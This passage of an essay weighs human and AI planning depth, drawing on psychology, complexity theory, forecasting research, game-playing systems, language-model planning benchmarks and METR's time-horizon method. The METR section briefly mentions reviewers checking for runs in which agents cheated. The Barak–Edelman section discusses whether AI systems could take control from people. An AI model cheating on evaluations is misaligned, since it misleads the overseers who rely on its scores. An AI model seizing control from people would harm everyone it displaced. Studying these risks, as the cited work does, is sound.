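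The usual reply is that people inherit their aids too. The couple didn't invent the mortgage, the calendar, arithmetic or reading, and Agüera y Arcas notes that only a tiny proportion of people could read until a few generations ago. If relying on borrowed aids disqualifies the agent, it disqualifies nearly everyone. The objector can correctly answer that humanity as a whole invented these things, but the claim is then about civilisation rather than what a person can do.

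The reply works less well when the harness contains the plan. A harness that lists every step of one kind of job leaves the model little to plan, while one that only stores and returns text supplies only memory. Researchers can try to separate the contributions of model and harness by running one model in several harnesses and several models in one harness. Chen and colleagues still count this separation among the field's most consequential open measurement problems, so we can't tell from an agent's success on a long task alone how much planning the model did.

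### Equal constraints

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they compared adults with infants and apes. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows their solution and argues that researchers should equalize the constraints on performance, or allow for them, before inferring a difference in competence.

Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they know nothing about gravity or only that they have poor control of their hands. When experimenters showed infants puppet shows, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they expected the objects to fall. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may lack the right vocal tract for English, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

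Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer, using examples from image recognition.

- **Limit the machine like a person.** Tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network mistake a cat for a dog, though people see no change. When researchers made networks view pictures through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool them made the cat look like a dog to people too.
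- **Limit people like the machine.** Networks confidently labelled some meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", but they had to choose from a fixed list. People who also had to choose from a list agreed with the networks more often than chance.
- **Fit the task to each side.** People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, and then they suddenly fail. Networks seemed to get worse gradually, but the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit networks, the networks failed suddenly as well.

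One difference that survived was in judging whether two shapes were the same. Nine networks of a then-standard design did little or no better than chance at this. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned almost nothing after a million. Firestone thought this showed a real gap in what those networks could learn. In 2023, Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues found that some networks of a newer design could learn the relation and apply it almost perfectly to unfamiliar shapes. The gap was real, but it was limited to networks with a particular design and training.

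The same rule applies to planning. Someone timetabling thirty lessons in her head, for five teachers and six rooms, will probably lose track within minutes. With paper and an hour, she may well manage it. If she does, she understood all along what a timetable requires, and it was her memory that failed.

A language model that must answer immediately, without tools or written reasoning, is in a similar position to a person working without paper. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, models that could write out their reasoning got much further than those that could not. Anyone who excuses a person's errors because she had no paper has to excuse the model's errors too, or let both write out their work.

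The rule is easy to abuse, because a system's defenders can always blame a failure on one more constraint. They can also include the answer in the help they give it, and anyone can produce a timetable by copying a finished one. But when a system has had enough memory, time and clear instructions and still fails, as Nim did, the better explanation is that it lacks the competence.

### The idealised human

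Testing people and AI systems under fair conditions is not enough if the human standard is unrealistic. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) calls the bias of scoring animals and machines against an inflated picture of human competence "anthropofabulation". Buckner complains that researchers have scrutinised the performance of AI systems far more sceptically than the human performance they compare it with. On the deflationary view, the claims that people plan arbitrarily far ahead and that they know what they know both rest on such an inflated picture.

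Economists also often assumed that people know their options, work out the consequences and pick the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people make these calculations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed instead that people simplify, an idea he later called bounded rationality. Someone selling a house might settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, without working out whether a better one is likely.

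Simon estimated how much such shortcuts reduce the search in chess. Eight moves by each player from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, and a player who examined one every second would need about 30 million billion years. In two positions that Simon tried, looking for a clearly winning position and then checking the opponent's replies cut the number to fewer than 100. A player who looks eight moves ahead in this way leaves almost every possible future unexamined. Knowing which futures to ignore may be the real skill, as defenders of human planning can argue, but having that skill is different from being able to plan without limit.

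The classic work suggesting that people know themselves less well than they think is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

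Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who explain their choices are often just naming a plausible cause. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a female job applicant's file and rate her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The participants then said how much each detail had influenced their ratings, and people who had never seen the file guessed how such details would affect their own judgment.

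| Quality rated | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses | Participants' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

These figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The participants were accurate about intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses matched the true effects just as well, at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of looking inward only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Researchers can use this test of privileged access on language models as well as people.

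Their evidence had weaknesses, and they admitted several. They had deliberately chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the review selective and argued that participants might have been responding to cues from the experimenters. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study asked people about the causes of their decision, not the process of deciding.

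Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, gave people a better chance to show what they knew. Participants made 100 choices between imaginary homes described by nine features, such as size and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in a repeat, and 0.57 in a version with films.

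Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy did worse than the participant, so people passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had set. They also did much better than experts expected. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, the average guess was 0.44. However, unlike the stocking shoppers, the participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. Only a third to a half of them correctly identified their whole method of choosing, though guessing would have succeeded one time in six.

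Nisbett and Wilson were therefore too pessimistic, at least about choices like these. Neither their studies nor the newer ones tested whether people know which of their answers are right, and someone can misidentify why she chose an answer and still have good reason to be confident in it. For evidence on whether people know this, deflationists rely on findings of overconfidence and on the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

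### Which human?

Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, advises readers to examine the human benchmark whenever an AI system is said to have beaten people. His example is a 2023 study of 195 medical questions from Reddit, in which raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians'. The model was GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones. The human benchmark was also weak, because the doctors were answering strangers on a forum and might do better with patients in person.

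Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, propose standards for measuring human performance in comparisons with AI. Even with careful measurement, researchers must still choose which people to measure. An AI system that solved 85% of Campitelli and colleagues' Tower of London puzzles would have beaten their psychology students and lost to their chess players. *Levels of AGI* uses skilled adults, and calls a system "competent" if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult and "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile.

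Which people to compare with AI depends on the question. The claim that only humans can do something is true if at least one person can do it and no machine can, so the comparison should be between the best human and the best machine. For a couple deciding whether an AI agent should plan their wedding, the relevant comparison is with whoever would otherwise plan it. A test meant to show what all humans share has to be one that every human passes. Firestone points out that a small child, who has a human brain, would probably score poorly on a test of how closely a system's behaviour resembles that of a human brain.

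Human planning looks most nearly unlimited when institutions do it. Finland has built a repository meant to isolate nuclear waste for 100,000 years, while a typical adult without paper may struggle to plan next term's timetable. But no single person understands the whole repository, and its engineers rely on records, laws and colleagues who will outlive them. If institutional planning is the human standard, the comparable AI system is many agents sharing records over a long period, not one model answering one question. Institutions can also judge their own work better than most individuals can, but they often do so by hiring auditors, whose knowledge comes from outside observation rather than privileged access.

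## Whether people can plan arbitrarily far ahead

A person can think about a date 100,000 years away without an institution's help, since the year takes only six digits to write. Planning for that year is much harder. Anyone who says that people can plan arbitrarily far ahead has to show that people can not only think about a distant time but also work out what to do about it.

### The argument from recursion

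The usual argument starts from recursion, which Corballis describes in *The Recursive Mind* as the ability to embed thoughts within other thoughts. He thinks this ability sets people apart. One example he gives, in Scientific American's *Why Language and Thought Resemble Russian Dolls*, is maps within maps, in which his office is in his house, his house is in his city, and so on up to the world.

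The argument is modelled on grammar. A speaker who can say "the dog that barked at the cat" can add "that chased the rat", and English grammar sets no limit on how many such clauses she can add. Similarly, if she can think of an event, she can think of the year after it and then apply the same rule to the result, so there is no last year she can think about. Corballis also holds that recursion was part of thought before it was part of language. DeWitt (2013), in *Language evolution and recursive thought*, contrasts this with the view of Noam Chomsky and colleagues, who proposed that recursion in grammar is recent and unique to people.

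The argument shows that there is no fixed limit on how distant a time people can think about. But it doesn't show how many steps ahead they can plan, because someone can think about the year 3000 without working out a single step towards it. Nor does it show that their picture of that year is accurate. Corballis himself notes that people think about events outside their lifetimes using general knowledge, rather than by imagining themselves living through them.

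Redshaw adds that recursion comes in two forms, and only one is easy to extend. In the first, a speaker adds each new element at the end, as in "the dog that barked at the cat that chased the rat". A listener can follow this indefinitely because she only has to connect each animal to the next. In the second, a speaker puts each new element inside an unfinished one, as in "the rat that the cat that the dog barked at chased". A few more animals make such a sentence unintelligible. Redshaw thinks that people can extend an imagined scenario in the first way without limit. The limit on nesting one moment inside another applies to the second, and "I knew I would regret doing that" already has four levels.

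A plan can be a sequence of steps or a set of tasks nested inside one another. A rail journey with nine changes is long but easy to follow. It is harder to keep track of a repair that has to wait for a tool, which has to wait for a lift to the shop, which has to wait for someone to fix the car.

A defender can reply that these memory limits affect performance, not competence. With a pencil, most readers can work out who barked at whom. That's a fair reply, but a computer program with unlimited memory and time might be able to do as much.

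### Branching, complexity and chaos

When a person or a machine plans by comparing possible futures, the number of futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. With b options at each of d steps, there are bᵈ possible sequences. Ten options at each of ten steps give ten billion sequences, which a person examining one per second would need about 317 years to get through. Each further step multiplies the work by ten, so a planner ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead in the same time.

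A clever method might find a good plan without examining most of the sequences. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, asked whether any method could do this reliably. STRIPS is a format for planning problems that describes the world as a list of true-or-false conditions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can be taken, and postconditions, which are the changes it makes. For example, painting a wall might require "there is paint in the house" to be true, and it makes "the wall is dry" false. The problem is to determine whether any sequence of actions leads from the starting conditions to the goal.

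Bylander proved that deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. A computer can answer this question with a moderate amount of memory, but it is as hard as any other question that can be answered that way. Computer scientists generally assume that no method can answer it in a reasonable time in every case. The result holds even if each action has only two preconditions and two postconditions, and it applies to every type of planner, including those that break a problem into parts. Bylander also showed that the problem is NP-hard when each action has one precondition and one postcondition, which is also thought to rule out a method that is always fast. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) returns to that simplest case.

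Time is a bigger obstacle to long plans than memory. To find out whether a plan of up to a million steps exists, Bylander's procedure tries a possible halfway point, then does the same for each half, each quarter, and so on. It stores only about 20 situations at a time, but it may have to try an astronomical number of halfway points. The procedure is recursive and works for plans of any length. So if unlimited competence is enough for planning arbitrarily far ahead, a few lines of code can do it, and the claim that only humans can is false. People still have one advantage over the program in that they can think of new conditions and actions, whereas somebody has to give the program a complete list.

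Bylander's proof is about the worst case, and many everyday problems are much easier. Suppose someone has to rearrange several stacks of blocks. She can always do it by putting every block on the table and then building the new stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but a plan with a few extra moves may be good enough.

Chaos is a different sort of limit, because it would remain even if thinking took no time at all. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future. If the error doubles every D days, a forecast stays useful for

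T = D × log₂(E / e)

days, where e is the error at the start and E is the largest error the forecaster can accept. Suppose the error doubles every two days. Measurements a thousand times as precise then add 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. Adding a whole year would take measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as precise.

In all three cases, a huge improvement in the planner extends the plan by only a small fixed amount.

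| Limit | What improves a thousandfold | What the planner gains |
|---|---|---|
| Branching, with ten options at each step | Number of sequences examined | 3 more steps |
| Complexity, when a planner has to check every possible state | Number of states examined | About 10 more true-or-false conditions |
| Chaos, with errors that double every two days | Precision of the measurements | About 20 more days |

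Chaos limits some predictions more than others. A couple marrying next June can't find out now whether it will rain that afternoon, but they know that June is usually warmer than January, and they can book a marquee in case it rains.

### How many steps people look ahead

How far ahead people search is hard to measure because most of the search happens in their heads. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion possible positions.

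The researchers built a computer model of a player. It gives each position a quick score based on patterns such as three in a row, searches further along the most promising lines of play, drops the poor ones and sometimes misses a pattern. They adjusted the model until it best matched each person's moves, then measured the length of the line of play that it rated best for both sides. In ten players whose eye movements the researchers tracked, the squares the model searched tended to be those the player looked at.

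The estimated depth was four to six moves, counting both players' moves, so players planned only two or three of their own. Thirty people then played five sessions against the computer, and their depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or about one move in total. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on a chess-style rating scale. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones.

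Even four to six moves ahead may be too high an estimate. Players' own accounts and some earlier studies suggest lower numbers, and the estimate falls if the model stops searching when further search is unlikely to change its choice. van Opheusden and colleagues also note that the model plans the first few moves concretely and the later ones more loosely. In another experiment, they gave people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. More time led to deeper planning but not to better play, apparently because people with more time also overlooked more patterns.

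Psychologists have long argued about whether experts search more deeply or simply recognise good positions. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, consider the four-in-a-row study important to that debate. The study suggests that deep search and pattern recognition go together, since the better players were also better at remembering relevant patterns, and recognising a pattern quickly leaves more time to search further ahead. A chess grandmaster who has looked 40 plies ahead in a position where most replies are forced probably relies on both.

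People also choose which futures to ignore, and they don't always choose well. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. Two buttons led from each box to two others, and each move won or lost points. The volunteers had to make two to eight moves, so the longest problems had 256 possible routes. On half the trials, they had to choose the whole route before moving.

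Volunteers tended to stop thinking about a route when they reached a large loss, even if a large gain lay just beyond it. Of the 46 volunteers, 40 were more likely to stop at a large loss than elsewhere. In one group, this shortcut was harmless, because a route that avoided the large loss was always just as good. In the other two groups, the researchers made the loss smaller, so that going through it to reach the gain was often the best choice. Volunteers in these groups still stopped considering those routes, which lost them points. A model that examined every route predicted 77% of choices. The best model, which allowed for this habit and for an attraction to boxes that had previously brought good results, predicted 91%.

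Some career decisions may go wrong in the same way. A person who rejects a profession because the first two years are unpaid may never have considered what year ten would be like, even though she could easily have thought that far ahead if someone had asked her to.

### How people plan decades ahead with so little depth

People get around the branching limit mostly by dividing problems into parts. If a planner can split the ten-step problem into five separate two-step parts, each part has 100 sequences, so she has to examine only 500 instead of ten billion.

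Dividing a problem into parts sometimes makes it easy to plan to any depth. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 discs take 1,048,575 moves, or about 12 days at one move a second. But a player can describe the whole solution in one sentence: move all the discs except the largest to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the others on top of it, using the same rule for each smaller pile. Anyone who understands this rule has a correct plan for any number of discs. This is the best case for the recursion argument, although a short computer program can solve the puzzle too. The rule works because moving each smaller pile is the same puzzle with fewer discs. Planning a career or a marriage rarely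 divides up this way.

A twenty-year-old might want to own a veterinary practice by the time she is forty. If she had ten options every week, there would be 10¹⁰⁴⁰ possible sequences of choices over those twenty years. She thinks instead about five stages: getting into veterinary school, qualifying, working for somebody else, saving a deposit and buying a practice. With three ways of completing each stage, there are only 243 combinations, and she will probably consider a handful.

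She then works out only the first stage in detail. She has to apply by October, so she needs work experience this summer. To get it, she should write to some kennels this week. The rest of the plan stays partial, much like the plan of Bratman's traveller to Boston. Her plan reaches twenty years ahead, but it has only five broad steps and three detailed ones.

Leaving the later stages vague also protects her from errors about the future, because a less detailed plan fits more possible futures. If interest rates change or her bank closes, she can still plan to save a deposit, but she might have to revise a plan to pay £300 a month into a particular account until she is thirty-eight.

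At thirty-one, she finds that large companies have bought most of the practices in her area and that prices have doubled. She didn't foresee this at twenty, but she can keep the first four stages of her plan and change the last to a partnership, or to a practice in a cheaper town. Each time she checks her situation, she replaces an old forecast with a new observation, so the errors in the old forecast stop growing. Similarly, a driver gets from London to Edinburgh by correcting her course every second or so, which she couldn't do by setting the steering wheel once at the start.

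All this depends on the stages being fairly independent, and sometimes they aren't. The loan that paid for veterinary school may be why no bank will lend her the money to buy a practice. Her plan looked fine as a list of five stages, but she couldn't carry out the last one. Bylander cites work on a test that identifies planning problems where this can't happen, because every general solution has a detailed version, but nobody can run that test on a person's life. Revising the plan also helps little with actions she can't undo, such as having a child or selling the only house she could afford.

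### How accurate distant foresight is

Plans also depend on forecasts, and people rarely find out how accurate their long-range forecasts were. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, points out that many old forecasts are too vague to score. It also gives examples that are clear enough, including a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly, and most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

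Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) ran a more systematic test in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether various borders would change. Some forecasters were specialists in the subject they were judging.

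The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. The last row for each subject shows the score a forecaster would have got by giving every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change happened. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody could have known that share in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
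| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Same probability for every case | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders:** specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Same probability for every case | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Forecasts became less accurate with distance but were still better than the simple rule at 25 years. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to three commentators, also reports how well the forecasts separated the cases that happened from those that didn't, measured by AUROC. For nuclear weapons, the specialists' AUROC fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, and the non-specialists' from 0.93 to 0.89. For borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75 in both groups. On average, the specialists had given the three countries that declared themselves nuclear powers (Pakistan, North Korea and India) a more than 70% chance of doing so within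 25 years.

These numbers are impressive, but the questions were fairly easy because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly. They say it would be far-fetched to expect anyone to name the American president 25 years ahead. The samples were also small, and only three countries in the nuclear set changed status. The results could have been different if events had gone another way. The specialists had put Iran's chance of getting nuclear weapons at 52%, and Tetlock and colleagues think the specialists' advantage would have disappeared if a nuclear-armed Iran had set off a chain reaction across the region.

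The researchers and one of the commentators, Daniel Treisman, attribute the difference between the two subjects to how regular their causes are. Building a bomb requires particular technology, money and political motives, each of which a specialist can check for, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons.

Planning also requires forecasting what would happen under each option, which this study didn't test. Another commentator, Paul Poast, said that a policymaker gains little from hearing that Iran has a 30% chance of going nuclear, and would rather know what would raise or lower that chance. Someone choosing between sanctions and talks, for example, needs a forecast for each. They see the result of only the option they choose, so it is hard to learn from experience which would have been better.

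An accurate forecast affects a plan only if the planner cares about what it describes. People usually give less weight to a reward the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. At a rate of 5% a year, $1,000 in 50 years counts for about as much as $87 today. A person who discounts at that rate will put little effort into planning for the distant future, even if she can predict it accurately.

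### Whether it pays to look further ahead

Being very good at long-range planning may not be much of an advantage if distant events are hard to predict. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued this in a 2022 essay about whether AI systems could take control from people. They compared a company run by an AI system with one run by a person who has AI engineers and advisers.

They reasoned that a skilled forecaster does much better than a simple rule over short and medium periods. Over longer ones, chaos and other people's unpredictable behaviour bring even the best forecaster down to the level of the simple rule, and more skill doesn't help. They therefore expected AI systems to have a large advantage in engineering, where people can test work as soon as it is finished, and a much smaller one in setting strategy for a company or a country. They also cited Swedish men's scores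 on army entrance tests. Chief executives and politicians, whose decisions take years to play out, scored lower than people in professions such as medicine and engineering.

Several readers disagreed, including the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who objected to the use of chaos theory. The theory's standard results concern systems that stay within fixed bounds and eventually show no trace of where they started. Wealth and technology, however, have kept growing for centuries, so an early lead can last. Barak and Edelman answered that such trends are the predictable part of the future, and that a simple rule captures them about as well as a complicated one.

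That answer works for a forecaster who only watches, but less well for a planner who can act. A simple rule may predict that an industry will grow by 3% a year, but not which company will own most of it. Another reader pointed out that a very capable system wouldn't need elaborate long-range plans if it could win with a series of short ones. The veterinary student and the driver also accomplish a lot with short plans.

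The Swedish scores are weak evidence as well. If becoming a chief executive takes charm, luck and ambition as well as intelligence, chief executives will be less intelligent on average than people selected for intelligence alone. That could happen even if every extra point of intelligence made a chief executive better at the job. The scores also can't show what an ability far outside the human range would be worth.

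The forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues collected partly test whether skill matters less at greater distances. If it does, the gap between specialists and non-specialists should shrink as forecasts reach further ahead. On nuclear weapons the gap grew, from 0.05 on the AUROC scale at five years to 0.08 at 25. The sample was small, and the specialists' advantage was in knowledge rather than raw intelligence, but the result suggests that skill can still help more than 25 years ahead when the causes are regular. On borders, specialists had no clear advantage even at five years, so Barak and Edelman's limit, the point at which skill stops helping, may come much sooner there.

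## How far ahead AI systems plan

For decades, computer programs have been able to plan more steps ahead than people can, if someone gives them the rules. Classical planners solve problems like the STRIPS problems Bylander studied. Probably no planner is fast on every such problem, but good ones often find plans of hundreds of steps within minutes.

LAMA, a planner that Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal described in 2010, works partly by first solving an easier problem in which actions never undo anything. Suppose a van in London has to deliver parcels to Leeds and then collect one from London. In the easier problem, a van that has driven to Leeds is also still in London, so the planner never has to bring it back. Plans for the easier problem are quick to find, and their length roughly indicates how far away the real goal is. LAMA then explores the most promising situations first.

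Programs like this can also plan far into the future. Mining companies use optimisation software to decide which rock to dig in each year of a mine's life, which may last decades.

In a game, a planner also has to allow for an opponent. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind described in full in 2018, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. To choose a move, AlphaZero tries out many lines of play. At each position s along a line, it picks the move a with the highest value of

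Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average estimate from the lines searched so far that include the move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the position, N(s, a) is the number of times it then took this move, and c sets how much it explores. The second term is large for moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates the winner, and AlphaZero updates the averages along that line. After the search, AlphaZero plays the move it tried most often.

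AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, and like Simon's chess player, it searched only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations.

DeepMind's next system, MuZero, searched without being given the rules. It learned to predict the rewards and likely result of an imagined sequence of moves, and used those predictions to search. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned 57 Atari video games. But it had a fixed set of moves and a clear score, and it could start over as often as it needed. Someone planning a career has none of these advantages, so the real dispute is whether AI systems can plan in open-ended settings, where nobody has listed the options.

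### Language models on planning problems

A language model can start from an ordinary description of the setting. It can plan for distant dates as easily as a person can, and will write a savings plan for 2070 if asked. Planning depth is harder, and researchers have mostly tested it on the same formal problems they give classical planners.

The best-known test is PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022. GPT-4 solved about a third of its standard block-stacking problems, but almost none when the researchers gave the actions misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. In a related study by the group, 39 of 50 people produced a valid plan for a standard problem.

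In September 2024, an early version of o1 solved 98% of the standard problems and 53% of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24% of longer problems, which needed at least 20 steps. A classical planner solved all the standard problems in about a quarter of a second each.

The gap between language models and dedicated planning programs soon narrowed. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested three models on problems from a recent planning competition and compared them with the planner LAMA. GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA. All three models did worse when the researchers disguised the names in the problems, but the drop was smaller than in earlier studies. GPT-4's failures are therefore outdated evidence that language models can't produce long plans.

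The disguised problems have the same logic as the originals, so a model that does worse on them is relying partly on familiar words. This is a weakness in a planner, and the classical planner LAMA doesn't have it. People may have it, though, because a person told to "attack" one object and "feast" it from another would probably struggle too. A fair comparison would also test people on the disguised problems.

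Producing a long plan doesn't require much look-ahead if each step is fairly obvious once the previous one is done. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, from January 2026, argues that language models usually plan this way. When they reason step by step, they tend to choose whatever looks best at the time, and an early choice that looks good may spoil the result much later. The researchers built a method that makes the model explore later consequences and use them to revise its estimate of the first action. With this method, a model with 8 billion parameters often did better than the much larger GPT-4o, which reasoned in the usual way.

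*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* studied language models playing the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues used with people. The models wrote about positions several moves ahead, but a formula that ignored those positions predicted their moves best. A model's written reasoning can therefore look deeper than the planning behind its choice. By contrast, people who search deeper in the same game tend to play better.

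These two results concern language models choosing moves by themselves. An engineer can add a search to the harness, as Kambhampati and colleagues recommended, or the model can write and run a search program. By the parity argument, the agent then deserves credit for the plan, at least when it wrote the program.

### Looking ahead inside a model

Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and looked at the model's internal activity before it started the next line. The word "rabbit" was already active, and the model then wrote a line that ended with it. The experiment, reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), tested a smaller version of Newport's claim that a language model cannot think about the last line of a poem while it writes the first.

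The activity might have been a side effect with no influence on the line, so the researchers changed it. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they put in "green", which doesn't rhyme, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the word they had put in about 70% of the time. The model had chosen an ending in advance and was writing towards it, which fits the definition of planning in at least a modest sense, though it was planning only one line ahead.

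In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found similar evidence in chess. They studied the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero, with its search turned off. In positions with a single clear best line, they could use the network's internal activity to predict the player's move two turns later with 92% accuracy. When they disturbed the activity linked to that future move, the network played much worse. The network had apparently learned to look ahead within a single pass from input to output, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

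Both cases contradict the claim that a network without a loop can't represent the future at all. But the planning in them is much shallower than what a person can do with pencil and paper, or what a model can do by writing out its reasoning.

### Long execution without a long plan

An agent can also carry out many steps with hardly any look-ahead if someone else supplies the plan. To check that earlier mistakes were causing later ones in their running-total test, Sinha and colleagues gave models made-up records of earlier turns and varied how many of the totals were wrong. The more errors a record contained, the worse the models did on the next step, even though the step was no harder. Training the models to reason fixed this, but making them larger didn't.

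The Tower of Hanoi has become the favourite example in this debate because adding discs easily makes the solution longer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models solved the puzzle with a few discs but failed completely with around ten or more. They failed at about the same point even when the prompt included the method. Critics replied that the full list of moves soon becomes too long for a model to write in one answer, and that the models could write a short program to solve the puzzle.

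The critics were right that solutions to the largest puzzles wouldn't fit within the token limit. Solving a puzzle with 13 discs would take over 80,000 tokens at about ten tokens per move, and the researchers allowed only 64,000. But ten discs would take only about 10,000 tokens, so the limit doesn't explain every failure.

Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, to complete the million-odd moves of the 20-disc puzzle without a mistake. For each move, they used several fresh copies of the model, each of which received only the current position, the previous move and a rule for the next one. The copies voted until one answer was a fixed number of votes ahead of any other. The system also threw out answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because those were more likely to be wrong.

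The voting explains most of the success. If each vote is right with probability p, and the winning answer needs a lead of k votes, then the chance that the right move wins is at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p at 99.8% and k at 3, the chance of a wrong move is about 8 in a billion, so the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error is about 99%. A single copy with the same accuracy would have less than one chance in 10⁹¹¹ of doing so. The formula assumes the copies make mistakes independently, which is why discarding suspicious answers helps.

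Meyerson and colleagues showed that compounding errors need not stop an unreliable model from working for a million steps. This isn't evidence that the model could plan that far ahead, because people had supplied the plan as a rule to follow, and each copy of the model only had to work out the next move.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most work that people pay for is less repetitive than moving discs. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure how well agents handle longer and more varied tasks. Its suite mainly contains tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with instructions and a score that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

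1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. It puts the model in a harness and makes adjustments using a small set of practice tasks.
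3. It runs the agent six times on every task in a separate, larger set.
4. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and the reviewers settle the final scores.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's original paper on the method, found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. That corresponds to a β of about 0.86. An agent with a time horizon of two hours would then have these chances:

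| Time the task takes a person | Agent's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

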